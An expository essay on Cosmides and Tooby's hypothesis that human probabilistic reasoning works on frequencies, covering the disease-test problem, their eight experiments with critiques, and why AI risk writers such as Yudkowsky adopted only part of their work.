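# The frequentist-mind hypothesis in evolutionary psychology and its selective uptake in AI risk writing

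## Background: probability problems, evolved minds and AI risk writing

The frequentist hypothesis in evolutionary psychology holds that some of the mind's mechanisms for reasoning under uncertainty take frequencies as input (it rained on 6 of the last 10 days), give frequencies as output, and obey rules of probability. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, set it out in 1996 in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, building on a proposal by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer.

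Four years earlier, Cosmides and Tooby had made a claim about goals, that organisms do not pursue reproduction as such but run the mechanisms that natural selection built into their ancestors. Writers who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, have adopted and quoted this claim. They seem to have used the claim about frequencies far less, and they based their view of human judgment on the research that Cosmides and Tooby were disputing. Both claims rest on the same account of how minds evolved, so it is puzzling that they were received so differently. It is also unclear whether the difference is as large as it looks.

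### A test for a rare disease

Much of the dispute over human reasoning concerns one short word problem, which Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978. A disease affects 1 in 1,000 people. A test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5 of every 100 healthy people test positive. Someone tests positive, and nothing is known about their symptoms. What is the chance that they have the disease?

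One way to find the answer is to count. Among 1,000 people, one has the disease, and that person tests positive if the test never misses a case. The other 999 are healthy, but 5% of them, about 50, test positive too. So about 51 people test positive, and only one of them, just under 2%, has the disease.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer by formula. Write H for the hypothesis that the person has the disease and D for the data, a positive result; p(H|D) then means the probability of H given D. The rule is:

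p(H|D) = p(H) × p(D|H) / [p(H) × p(D|H) + p(not-H) × p(D|not-H)]

The term p(H) is the prior probability, the chance of disease before anyone sees the result. With the numbers from the problem:

p(H|D) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.001 / 0.05095 ≈ 0.02

Cosmides and Tooby point out that the answer of 2% depends on two assumptions the original wording leaves open. The first is that the test detects every case. This has little effect on the answer, since a test that caught only 80% of cases would lower it to 1.6%. The second, that the person comes at random from the whole population, has a much larger effect. If doctors gave the test only to a group in which 1 person in 10 was ill, a positive result would mean a 69% chance of disease.

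Casscells and colleagues put the problem to faculty, staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School. Only 18% gave the correct answer, 2%, while 45% answered 95%. Subtracting the 5% false positive rate from 100% gives 95%, but this confuses the share of healthy people who test positive (5%) with the share of positive results that come from healthy people (about 98%). The philosopher Stephen Stich, in *Is Man a Rational Animal?*, calls it "a bit alarming, to put it mildly" that the same people were diagnosing real patients. Doctors have not obviously improved since. In a later study of 24 senior physicians, 26 residents and a handful of medical students, summarized by the emergency-medicine teaching site Sinai EM, fewer than a quarter could work out what a positive result meant.

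The error, which psychologists call base-rate neglect, is to judge how likely a case is from the specific evidence while ignoring how common such cases are. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had studied it in 1973 with an experiment that Stich describes in detail. They told half their subjects that a set of 100 personality sketches came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told the other half the reverse. Both groups then read about Jack, a careful man who likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and gave almost the same high probability that he was an engineer. Dick's sketch contained nothing that bore on his profession, and the median estimate in both groups was 50%. Yet when subjects had no sketch, their median estimates were 30% and 70%, exactly the base rates. The subjects knew how to use the base rate but ignored it when they were given even an uninformative description.

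### Linda

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging "A and B" more probable than A alone. Its best-known example, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), describes Linda, who is 31, single, "outspoken and very bright", and has a philosophy degree. At university she cared deeply about social justice and discrimination and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. In the shortest version of the problem, the reader decides whether "Linda is a bank teller" or "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" is more probable.

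Of 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, 85% picked the longer statement. It cannot be the more probable one, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This follows from the conjunction rule, p(A and B) ≤ p(A), which holds for any A and B. In a longer version, people ranked eight statements that included these two. The rule was broken by 89% of undergraduates with no training in statistics and by 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in statistics.

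Tversky and Kahneman explained the result by representativeness. They argued that people answer a question about probability by judging how well the description fits the category, and Linda's description fits "feminist bank teller" better than "bank teller". When they gave another group of students an argument for each answer, 65% preferred the argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller.

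### Frequencies, single events and the meaning of probability

Both the disease problem and the Linda problem are about one person. A single-event probability is how likely one particular event is, such as a 2% chance that this patient is ill. A frequency is how often something happens in a group, such as 1 in 51 people who test positive being ill. The arithmetic can be the same for both, but statisticians have long disagreed about whether a probability for one patient means anything.

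Frequentists hold that probability is relative frequency within a stated group, the reference class. Cosmides and Tooby illustrate what this means for a single person with an example adapted from Richard von Mises, a pioneer of the frequentist theory. In their example, 4 in 100 American women between 35 and 50 get breast cancer in a year, as do 11 in 100 of those between 45 and 90, and 22 in 100 of those between 45 and 90 whose mothers had the disease. Mrs. X is 49 and her mother had breast cancer, so she belongs to all three groups. The groups give rates of 4%, 11% and 22%, but a strict frequentist would say that Mrs. X herself has no probability of getting the disease. Narrowing the group to her alone does not help, because a single case has no relative frequency.

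Bayesians, in the philosophical sense, take probability to be a degree of confidence, so a probability for Mrs. X makes sense to them. But two reasonable people who start from different priors can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Cosmides and Tooby illustrate this with their own hypothesis, supposing that the experimental results have probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. A skeptic who began at 0.2 should then move to 0.37, and a more sympathetic reader who began at 0.6 should move to 0.78.

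Frequentists and Bayesians both accept Bayes' rule, because it follows from the basic axioms of probability. It works as well on counts ("how many of the women who test positive have cancer?") as on degrees of confidence. When psychologists ask whether people reason in a Bayesian way, they are asking whether people's answers match what the rule would give, however people reached them. Cosmides and Tooby write "bayesian" with a small b to mark this sense. A frequentist mind, one that works with counts, could therefore still be bayesian.

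The form of the counts also matters. Natural frequencies are counts obtained by observing cases one by one, and they preserve the base rate. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) gives an example with 100 people. Ten are infected, and 6 of those test positive; 90 are not infected, and 18 of those test positive. The chance that a person with a positive result is infected is 6 out of 6 + 18, or 25%. The counts already include the base rate, so the calculation doesn't require multiplying by it. "Of every 1,000 infected people, 600 test positive" is also a frequency, but it uses a new total of 1,000 infected people and no longer shows how rare infection is.

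Johnson and Tubau also warn against treating percentages and single events as the same thing. "10% of people are infected" is a percentage about a group, while "she has 10 chances in 100 of being infected" uses whole numbers about one person. If an experiment changes both the number format and the question, researchers cannot tell which change helped. Researchers also disagree about why natural frequencies help. According to the nested-sets account, natural frequencies help by showing which groups contain which, so the mind does not need to be specially tuned to frequencies.

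### Two research programs in psychology

Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases program, which Tversky and Kahneman began around 1970, explain errors of judgment by mental shortcuts, or heuristics. They usually ask questions whose answers follow from logic or statistics and look for mistakes in a consistent direction. Representativeness is one such shortcut. Another is availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The researchers also documented overconfidence. On fairly hard factual questions, people who say they are 100% sure are right about 80% of the time.

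Kahneman and Tversky compared these errors to optical illusions, which interest students of vision because they expose how normal sight works. They described heuristics as economical and usually effective, but they wrote in 1973 that people "do not appear to follow the calculus of chance". Their colleagues Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein went further in 1976, writing that humans had not had the chance to evolve "an intellect capable of dealing conceptually with uncertainty".

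In their work on evolutionary psychology, Tooby and Cosmides started from what a mental mechanism evolved to do. They argue in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* that because evolution designed the machinery behind intelligent behavior, knowing how evolution builds organisms should help explain how that machinery works. According to Stich, the field has three central theses. The first is that the mind contains a great many domain-specific mechanisms, each specialized for one kind of problem, such as recognizing faces. The second is that these mechanisms are used for reasoning and forming beliefs as well as for perception and language. The third is that they are adaptations, which natural selection shaped to solve problems our ancestors faced. Tooby and Cosmides described the resulting mind as "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers".

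In this theory, the ancestral environment is the set of recurring conditions under which selection shaped a species' mechanisms. For most of human evolution, those were the conditions of small foraging bands. A mechanism that served people well there may misfire in a modern city, and the stock example is a taste for sugar and fat. An organism that keeps running such a mechanism after it stops helping reproduction is called an adaptation-executer. Cosmides and Tooby apply the same thinking to probability. Their research center, the Center for Evolutionary Psychology, gives the example of a weather forecast. A hunter-gatherer could notice that it had rained on 6 of the last 10 days, but never observed a 60% chance of rain today. The center therefore favors ecological rationality, the view that reasoning should be judged by how well it fits the environment in which it is used.

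### Early AI risk writing

AI risk writing is the essays, papers and books since about 2000 arguing that advanced AI could be catastrophic. It developed outside academic psychology and started from an idea of the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that machines able to improve their own intelligence would soon surpass the people who built them. He called this process an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Singularity Institute aimed to prevent such an explosion from causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky worked at the institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

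Yudkowsky has been the most prolific of these writers, from early technical documents to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares. Human psychology had two roles in his early work. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long design document on how to give an AI benevolent goals, used the human mind as a point of comparison and discussed how an AI's psychology was likely to differ. Human psychology also mattered because humans would be judging the danger. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) reviewed availability, hindsight bias, the Linda problem and other findings of the heuristics-and-biases program, as a warning to anyone estimating the odds of human extinction. The chapter was a draft for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008 with a companion chapter by Yudkowsky on AI. In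 November 2007, between the draft and the book, Yudkowsky posted *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, a short essay on taste buds, chocolate and screwdrivers. It cites only "The Psychological Foundations of Culture", by Tooby and Cosmides.

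## Cosmides and Tooby's case that people reason well with frequencies

The chapter that Yudkowsky cited in 2007 appeared in 1992. *Cognition* received Cosmides and Tooby's paper on probability in September of that year and published it in 1996, so the claim about goals and the claim about frequencies come from the same period of their work. The paper combines an evolutionary argument about the kind of information a reasoning mechanism should use with eight experiments on the disease problem. A reader can accept the experimental results and still doubt the evolutionary argument.

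### Where the idea came from

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, had made two claims about the errors that Tversky and Kahneman reported. His statistical claim was that most experimenters had asked about single events, which frequentists place outside probability theory, so the answers could not violate its rules. By the psychologists' standard, he wrote, even the frequentist von Mises would be guilty of bias. His psychological claim was that people with no training in statistics may also distinguish single events from frequencies. If they do, their answers should change when the experimenter asks for a frequency. He collected examples in which asking for frequencies reduced or eliminated errors such as overconfidence and the conjunction fallacy.

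Gigerenzer's examples already included Cosmides and Tooby's main results, from a 1990 manuscript. But he said little about why a mind would favor frequencies, beyond remarking that people seem to register them almost automatically and that probabilities are recent tools in evolutionary terms. Cosmides and Tooby tried to explain why. They also set aside his claim about statistics, writing that they were "emphatically not taking sides" on whether frequentists or Bayesians are right about what probability is. Their proposal is about how certain mental mechanisms work, and it could be true even if the Bayesians are right.

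### Whether people are too limited for Bayes' rule

Many psychologists found it natural for people to rely on rules of thumb. Herbert Simon had argued in the 1950s that a mind with limited capacity must simplify its problems and settle for answers that are good enough. Tversky and Kahneman credited him with helping inspire their research program. Cosmides and Tooby accept Simon's general point but deny that it applies to probability.

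Cosmides and Tooby start from the comparison between errors of judgment and optical illusions. The visual system has to guess the size and shape of objects because the light reaching the eye does not determine them, and no exact method can recover them. Probability problems do have an exact method, Bayes' rule, which a pocket calculator can apply with a line or two of code. Color vision and learning grammar require far more complicated processing. The difficulty of a task also depends on what is performing it. People easily remember the gist of Little Red Riding Hood but struggle with a 20-digit number, while the reverse was true of computers at the time. Whether Bayes' rule is hard for people therefore depends on whether they have machinery suited to it, which is the point in dispute.

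Evolution leaves organisms with some limitations. The human eye has a blind spot because its nerve cells project from the front of the retina and have to leave the eye somewhere. Cosmides and Tooby ask for an equally specific explanation of why people would reason poorly about statistics. Without one, they argue, attributing errors to mental limitations only restates that people get the problems wrong.

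They also point to animals with much smaller brains. Biologists who study foraging have found that some birds and insects, including bumblebees, choose where to feed in ways that fit sophisticated statistical models. John Staddon, who studied animal learning, argued that basic forms of learning in animals from sea snails to humans have the formal structure of Bayesian inference. Cosmides and Tooby conclude only that a human mechanism of this kind is not implausible. They are right to stop there, because even if bees have such a mechanism for choosing flowers, people may not have one they can use on a written problem about a medical test.

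### From hunting to stored counts

For the positive part of their argument, Cosmides and Tooby follow the vision scientist David Marr, who studied sight by asking what information is available to the eye. They ask what information about chance would have reached people in the ancestral environment. Nobody collected statistics, so people had only what they had seen themselves and what a handful of companions told them. The companions could not have told them much in figures, since many languages of small foraging bands have few number words.

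Suppose a group is deciding whether to hunt in the north canyon. Today's hunt will either succeed or fail, so the hunters cannot observe its 0.25 chance of success, but they can remember that 5 of their last 20 hunts there succeeded. Cosmides and Tooby infer that any mechanism that evolved for reasoning about chance should take counts as input, because natural selection cannot fit a mechanism to a kind of information that organisms never receive.

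Cosmides and Tooby argue that the mind should keep the counts, because turning 5 out of 20 into 0.25 and forgetting the rest would throw away useful information. The figure 0.25 doesn't show how many hunts it is based on, and 5 successes in 20 are more reliable evidence than 1 in 4. A hunter who remembers only 0.25 also cannot update it accurately. If the next hunt fails, 5 out of 20 becomes 5 out of 21, or about 24%, but the new figure would be 20% if the 0.25 had come from 4 hunts and almost 25% if it had come from 100.

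Their last reason is that a hunter with records of past hunts can regroup them. If the last 20 hunts were in summer and it is now winter, the previous winter's hunts may be a better guide. If the band has grown, a hunt that brings back only a small animal may no longer count as a success.

These reasons do not all support quite the same conclusion. A mind could handle sample size and updating by storing a degree of confidence along with the amount of evidence behind it, although "0.25, from 20 hunts" is equivalent to "5 out of 20". To regroup the hunts by season, the hunter must remember the season and catch of each one, because "5 out of 20" doesn't show which hunts took place in winter. The need to regroup therefore supports a good memory for individual cases at least as much as a mechanism that works on frequencies.

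People also need more than a count to decide what to do. Cosmides and Tooby describe a tree that might hide a predator. Even if the tree has been safe 95 times out of 100, walking around it can be the better policy, because a detour uses only a few calories and a predator could kill. Someone who saw only the detour might wrongly conclude that the walker had overestimated the danger. Cosmides and Tooby add that a stored frequency could also produce a feeling of confidence about today's hunt, so such feelings are not evidence against the hypothesis.

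From all this they derive four predictions:

1. People will perform differently on questions about a frequency and questions about the probability of a single event.
2. They will do better on frequency versions of a problem than on other versions.
3. The more a problem leads them to represent frequencies, the better they will do.
4. In the strong version of the hypothesis, their answers to frequency problems will satisfy some of the rules of probability, such as Bayes' rule.

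The fourth prediction is the boldest, since Kahneman and Tversky had written in 1972 that man "is not a Bayesian at all". The other three would also hold if counts made a problem easier to follow for reasons unconnected with evolution. Cosmides and Tooby don't say how many people should succeed, so no particular test score could refute their argument.

### Evidence from earlier studies

Besides their own data, Cosmides and Tooby cite a series of studies by Hasher, Zacks and colleagues, who found that people keep accurate track of how often things happen without trying to. People did no worse when given a competing task and no better with practice, and second-graders did as well as adults. A mechanism that develops in everyone without teaching should show this pattern.

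A 1978 study of stereotypes by McCauley and Stitt bears more directly on Bayes' rule. For traits such as efficiency, they asked people to estimate the percentage of Germans who are efficient, of the world's people who are efficient, of efficient people who are German, and of the world's people who are German. Under Bayes' rule, any three of these percentages determine the fourth. McCauley and Stitt used the other three estimates to calculate the percentage of Germans with a given trait, and the results correlated at 0.91 with the subjects' direct estimates.

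A correlation that high means the estimates rose and fell together as the rule requires, but not necessarily that they matched in size. The subjects were also estimating percentages, which Cosmides and Tooby later treated as a poor substitute for counts.

### Eight experiments on one problem

Cosmides and Tooby chose the disease problem for their own tests because even staff and students at Harvard Medical School had done so badly on it. If undergraduates with little or no training in statistics could solve it when it was worded in counts, the improvement would be hard to attribute to training. The subjects were paid Stanford students, recruited through advertisements, with an average age of 19.6. Each student got a booklet with a single problem and had no time limit. The eight experiments had seventeen conditions in total, with 25 students in each condition.

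In the basic counting version, 1 in every 1,000 Americans has disease X. Everyone with the disease tests positive, and so do 50 of every 1,000 healthy people. Cosmides and Tooby asked students to imagine a random sample of 1,000 Americans, drawn by lottery, and to fill in two blanks with the number of people who test positive and have the disease, and the total number who test positive.

This wording differs from the original in several ways. It uses counts in both the information and the question, explains what a false positive is, mentions that the test catches every case, and makes clear that the sample is random. Cosmides and Tooby therefore used the first four experiments to find out how well people could do, and the last four to find out which change was responsible.

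| Experiment | Wording of the problem | Question about | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original wording | One person's chance | 12% |
| 1 | Counts, with percentages repeated in brackets | How many people | 56% |
| 1 | The same, plus four guiding questions | How many people | 76% |
| 2 | Counts only | How many people | 72% |
| 2 | Counts only, plus four guiding questions | How many people | 72% |
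| 3 | Counts, with percentages repeated in brackets | How many people | 64% |
| 3 | Counts only | How many people | 80% |
| 4 | Counts, and the student draws the cases on a grid | How many people | 92% (84% under strict scoring) |
| 4 | Counts, with a finished picture | How many people | 76% |
| 5 | Clarified wording with a percentage | One person's chance | 36% |
| 6 | As in experiment 5, with a random sample | One person's chance | 40% (28% under the usual scoring) |
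| 6 | Original wording, with a false positive rate of 40% | One person's chance | 4% |
| 7 | As in experiment 5 | How many people | 64% |
| 7 | Counts only | One person's chance | 56% |
| 7 | Percentage, with a random sample | How many people | 60% |
| 8 | Percentage, with a random sample of 1,000 | How many people | 52% |
| 8 | Counts only, with no sample size | How many people | 68% |

Students at Stanford did as badly with the original wording as the people tested at Harvard had. Only 3 of the 25 students answered 2%, and 14 answered 95%. When the problem gave only counts, 72% and 80% of students in two separate groups answered correctly, an average of 76%.

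The mistakes changed as well. In the two counting conditions of the first experiment, only 1 student out of 50 answered 95%. A more common wrong answer was 1 in 1,000, which is the base rate. These students were giving the base rate too much weight rather than neglecting it. Cosmides and Tooby suspect that some of them had misread the question and were working out how many people are ill and also test positive, which is 1 in 1,000.

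Repeating the figures as percentages in brackets seemed to make the problem harder. Across the first three experiments, 60% of students solved the version with both formats, compared with 76% for the version with counts only. The difference disappeared when students first worked through four guiding questions in the booklet, such as how many of the 1,000 people would be healthy and test positive.

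### Drawing the cases

The fourth experiment produced the highest score in the paper. Students saw a grid of 100 squares, each standing for one person, and the disease now affected 1 person in 100. They had to circle the square of anyone who was ill, fill in the squares of those who would test positive, and then answer the same question as before. The correct answer is 1 out of 6. Cosmides and Tooby also accepted 1 out of 5, because 5% of 99 healthy people is 4.95 and a student might reasonably round that down to 4.

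On this basis 92% were right. However, two of those 23 students had reached 1 out of 5 by filling in five healthy people and forgetting that the sick person would test positive too. Counting these two as wrong lowers the score to 84%.

Another group saw the same grid already filled in, and 76% of them answered correctly, no more than with words alone. Cosmides and Tooby take the contrast as support for their third prediction, since the students who drew had to build their own representation of individual cases. But they also point out that solving the problem is trivial once the squares are right, because the student only has to count two sets of them. The 92% therefore measures how well people can turn a short description into a diagram and read off the result, and is weaker evidence about how they reason without a grid.

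In conditions where students had to state how many healthy people would test positive, some rounded 49.95 down to 49, as if 0.95 of a person made no sense. Nine students did this in each of the relevant conditions that gave only counts, compared with one where the problem also gave percentages. Cosmides and Tooby read this as a sign that counts lead people to think of separate individuals, while percentages lead them to think of a continuous quantity.

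### How much came from clearer wording

In their fifth experiment, Cosmides and Tooby tested whether people did better on the counting version just because it was more clearly written. They clarified the original problem without turning it into counts. They explained that healthy people sometimes test positive and that sick people always do, but kept the 5% figure and still asked for one person's chance of being ill. The share of correct answers rose from 12% to 36%. Clearer wording thus accounts for 24 of the 64 percentage points between the original problem and the average for counts-only versions, which leaves 40 points to attribute to the counts.

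Nine students solved the clarified version, and seven of them had written their working on the page. All seven had converted the problem's percentages into counts, for instance by supposing 1,000 people and finding 51 positives with one real case among them. The only student whose notes showed an attempt at Bayes' formula wrongly arrived at 99.905%. This pattern would be expected if the mind has a mechanism for frequencies, but also if counting is the easiest method for someone who has not learned the formula.

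### Separating the question from the numbers

A frequency version changes the format of both the information ("50 of every 1,000" instead of "5%") and the answer ("how many people" instead of "what is the chance that a person"). Either change might be responsible for the improvement, which is the confusion Johnson and Tubau warned about. To separate the effects, Cosmides and Tooby tested all four combinations. The table gives the share of correct answers when they pooled nine conditions from experiments 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

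| | Information as counts | Information as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Question about how many people | 73.3% (75 students) | 58.7% (75 students) |
| Question about one person's chance | 56% (25 students) | 38% (50 students) |

Within each column, students did worse when the question was about one person rather than how many people, by 17 points when the information came as counts and 21 points when it came as a percentage. Within each row, they did worse when the information came as a percentage rather than as counts, by 15 points when the question was about how many people and 18 points when it was about one person. Both effects were statistically significant in an analysis of variance, which tests them together, and there was no sign that one depended on the other. Giving counts and asking how many people each help separately, and doing both gives roughly the sum of the two benefits.

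The Stanford students who had counts and a clear description of a random sample still did worse if the final question was about one person. This is the best evidence in the paper that single events, and not just percentages, cause difficulty.

The pooling has some weaknesses. The nine conditions come from separately run experiments, and the lower left cell includes only 25 people. The 38% figure also depends on a scoring decision. In one of its two conditions, five students wrote ".02" in front of a percent sign. Cosmides and Tooby counted three of them as correct because they had noted 1/50 in their calculations. Under the usual scoring rule, the cell would fall to 32%. Counting them as correct worked against Cosmides and Tooby's own hypothesis.

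Asking students to imagine a random sample did not help, nor did mentioning that the sample contained 1,000 people. If an explicit group of people were enough to make the problem clear, these changes should have had some effect.

### What students meant by 95%

People can arrive at the answer of 95% in at least two ways. Gigerenzer had pointed out that one of them might be good Bayesian reasoning. Patients who get a test are seldom a random sample of the population, and a doctor who doesn't know what base rate to use might start from even odds, following the principle of indifference. With a prior of 50%, a false positive rate of 5% and a test that catches every case, Bayes' rule gives 1/1.05, or about 95%.

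Alternatively, people may misread the phrase "false positive rate" as the share of positive results that come from healthy people, and subtract it from 100%.

Cosmides and Tooby separated the two explanations by raising the false positive rate to 40%. A person who starts from even odds would now answer 1/1.4, or 71%, while a person who misunderstands the phrase would answer 60%. The correct answer, given the base rate of 1 in 1,000, is about 0.25%. Of the 25 students, 15 answered 60% and only one answered 71%. Those 15 make up 60% of the group, almost the same as the 56% who had answered 95% to the original problem.

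The result counts against the more flattering explanation Gigerenzer had suggested, at least for students. It also fits the fifth experiment, in which a plain explanation of false positives cut the share of 95% answers from 56% to 32%. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that 95% is the right answer to the problem as these students understood it, and so not an error of reasoning.

Attributing the students' error to unfamiliarity with the term may be too generous. Cosmides and Tooby themselves cite David Eddy's 1982 finding that many doctors mix up the same two quantities, and nearly a third of the students still answered 95% after reading a description that left little room to misunderstand the term.

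### Strength of the design

With 25 students in a condition, one student's answer changes the score by four percentage points. A score of 36% in a group that size is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 55%. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between 12% and 76%, but it matters for many of the finer comparisons, which concern gaps of 16 or 20 points.

Those comparisons are less firm than the paper's reported statistics make them look. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two wordings were equally easy. Cosmides and Tooby's p-values match one-tailed tests, which consider only differences in the predicted direction and so give half the value of the more usual two-tailed test. The reported p-value is 0.04 for the harm from added percentages, the benefit of drawing, and the drop from 76% to 56% when the question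 was about one person. With a two-tailed test, these values would be 0.08 or 0.09, above the conventional limit of 0.05. The two main effects in the analysis of variance do not have this problem.

All eight experiments also use one problem, nearly always with the same convenient numbers. "Of every 1,000 healthy people, 50 test positive" is not strictly a natural frequency, because it starts from a new total of 1,000 healthy people. But when only 1 person in 1,000 is ill, 999 are healthy, so a student can use the 50 as it stands. If 200 people in 1,000 were ill, the student would have to reduce the 50 to 40, because only 800 people would be healthy.

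The Center for Evolutionary Psychology now says that absolute frequencies are what matter, and gives the example of someone walking through a forest of apple and cherry trees. To judge whether a tree with red fruit is an apple tree, the walker needs to know only how many of the trees seen with red fruit were apple trees and how many were not. The 1996 problem comes close to giving such counts only because the disease is so rare.

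Lindberg (1995), in *The Frequency Presentation Effect*, a master's thesis at Simon Fraser University, raised similar doubts before Cosmides and Tooby's paper was in print. The counting version gave students a shared total of 1,000, so they only had to add 1 and 50, while the percentage version required them to multiply and divide. The scoring was also lenient, since a student who forgot the sick person and answered 1 out of 50 got the same credit as one who answered 1 out of 51. Cosmides and Tooby have a partial defense on the scoring, because none of the students who answered the guiding questions forgot that the sick person would test positive.

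When Lindberg gave 26 students the exact wording from 1996, 23% solved it, the same share as with percentages. In a further experiment, the numbers made the arithmetic equally hard in both formats, and the advantage of counts disappeared. These groups were as small as those at Stanford, and the results were erratic. In the experiment where 23% solved the original version, 50% solved a slightly different counting version. The Simon Fraser students were also earning course credit, not money. The thesis does not refute the finding, but it suggests that 76% is closer to the best result possible with counts than to a typical one.

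Navarrete and Mandel (2016), in *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, credit Cosmides and Tooby, along with Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, with starting a wave of research in which natural frequencies made people reason more like Bayesians. *Rethinking Rationality*, a philosophical assessment of the debate, describes the arguments and experiments for an evolved mechanism behind this improvement as "tantalizing" but far from conclusive.

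### Written numbers and an evolved mechanism

Cosmides and Tooby acknowledge that their evolutionary argument is about events people witness, while the students in the experiments read sentences with numbers in them. Number words are cultural, and by their own reasoning no mechanism could have evolved to take sentences such as "50 out of every 1,000" as input, so a written count is as new in evolutionary terms as a written percentage.

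Cosmides and Tooby answer that the students had learned number words and basic arithmetic in school, but most had never learned Bayesian reasoning, so an underlying mechanism must have supplied whatever else the problem required. On this view, written counts work because the mind can translate them into a form that this older mechanism accepts. Cosmides and Tooby add that if their subjects had been unable to understand statements about frequencies, people might have performed well only with events they had seen for themselves. Researchers have since explored this possibility with infants and animals.

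The weak step is the inference that any ability not taught in school must come from a specialized mechanism. Stanford students are generally good at solving unfamiliar problems. In the Simon Fraser thesis, participants who answered correctly scored somewhat higher on a mental aptitude test and had taken an average of about four mathematics and statistics courses, compared with about two for the rest. Lindberg treats the course figures as only a trend, but they are what one would expect if solving the problem draws on general ability and practice.

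Cosmides and Tooby also make no strong claim about the steps the mechanism follows. It might multiply and divide but take only frequencies as input, or it might do no arithmetic beyond counting. If it only counts, they write, the interesting part is how people keep track of overlapping groups, such as those who are ill and those who test positive. This is close to the nested-sets account, except that they suggest the mind may need to represent separate individuals before it can sort them into groups properly.

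### Mechanisms that do not count

Cosmides and Tooby claim only that at least one mechanism for reasoning about chance works on frequencies, and they think it likely that others do not. A lifetime is often too short to observe enough cases. Few people ever see anyone die of a snake bite, and a person who had to learn the danger from experience might die in the process. But snakes were dangerous for a great many generations, so the assumption that they are dangerous could evolve by natural selection. They cite a 1965 study of schoolchildren in Chicago, in which nearly all the five- and six-year-olds, asked what there was to be afraid of, named wild animals, most often snakes, lions and tigers.

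Food aversion in early pregnancy is another of their examples. Certain plant toxins raise the risk of miscarriage in the first three months, but no woman could discover this by keeping her own count. Cosmides and Tooby adopt Margie Profet's account, in which nausea and aversion to some foods protect the fetus as if the body already had information about the risk.

Sometimes knowledge of how the world works should override a count. If a dog has usually been under the bed, the bed is the first place to look, unless the owner has just sold the bedframe and the mattress is on the floor. Gigerenzer gives another example. Over a hundred years, one child has died from a crocodile attack in the river and a dozen have died falling from trees. Yesterday a crocodile ate the neighbor's child. The river still has fewer deaths, two compared with twelve, but a sensible parent will suspect that crocodiles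 have moved in and that the old numbers no longer apply.

Because the theory allows so many kinds of mechanism, it risks accommodating any result. A defender could attribute good performance to a problem's having reached the frequency mechanism, and bad performance to its having reached a different one or none. Cosmides and Tooby reduce this risk by specifying where the frequency mechanism should operate: in matters that change within a lifetime and that people observe often, such as the movements of game, the daily weather or, today, which first names are in fashion. Most people do not often observe the results of diagnostic tests. The disease problem was therefore not close to the situations in which, on Cosmides and Tooby's own theory, people should reason best, though it was a good choice for challenging the heuristics-and-biases program on its own ground.

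## The reply from the heuristics-and-biases researchers

In 1983, Kahneman and Tversky had already published an example in which counts reduced errors. They thought that asking "how many" helps people notice that one group contains another, so they can correct their first impression. This explanation did not involve evolution. They argued against Gigerenzer in 1996, and the dispute led to a joint experiment in 2001 and a replication twenty years later.

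### The health survey

Alongside the Linda problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a health survey of men in British Columbia. The students estimated what percentage of the men had had at least one heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had at least one heart attack. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of 147 students made it higher. Another 117 students read that the survey covered 100 men and estimated how many of the 100 belonged to each group. Only 25% made the error.

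Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a reference to individual cases leads people to picture the men as a set, which makes it easy to see that the older men with heart attacks are only some of the men with heart attacks. This is an early form of the nested-sets account, and another of their results supports it. When students working in percentages first had to estimate the share of men over 55, the error rate fell from 65% to 31%, almost as far as it fell with counts. An extra question about a percentage should not help a mind tuned only to frequencies, but it does draw attention to the two groups and how they overlap. With both counts and the extra question, the error rate was 11%.

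Tversky and Kahneman also had an example in which people made the error while estimating frequencies. Some students estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would find in four pages of a novel. Others estimated how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter they would find. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, yet the median estimates were 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7 for words with "n" in sixth place. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to availability, since "ing" words come to mind more easily. When students had a minute to list examples, they produced an average of 6.4 "ing" words and 2.9 words with "n" in sixth place.

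This result is awkward for the frequentist hypothesis, because the students had seen many words and were asked for a count. A defender could answer that nobody keeps track of words by their sixth letter, so the mind has no count to consult. That is plausible, but it means frequency questions help only when people have already sorted their experience into the right categories.

### The 1996 exchange

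In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky accused Gigerenzer of describing their work so inaccurately that readers would misunderstand the disagreement. Gigerenzer had objected to judging single-event probabilities by the rules of probability. Kahneman and Tversky replied that only two of the twelve biases in their best-known article, published in *Science* in 1974, involved such probabilities. The others included errors in estimating quantities and frequencies, which a frequentist can also call errors.

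They also denied ever treating heuristics as independent of a problem's content or wording. They had written in 1982 that logically equivalent problems can be easy or hard depending on the mental models they evoke. They complained that Gigerenzer used the benefit of stating problems in counts as evidence against them, even though they had discovered it themselves, at least for the conjunction fallacy.

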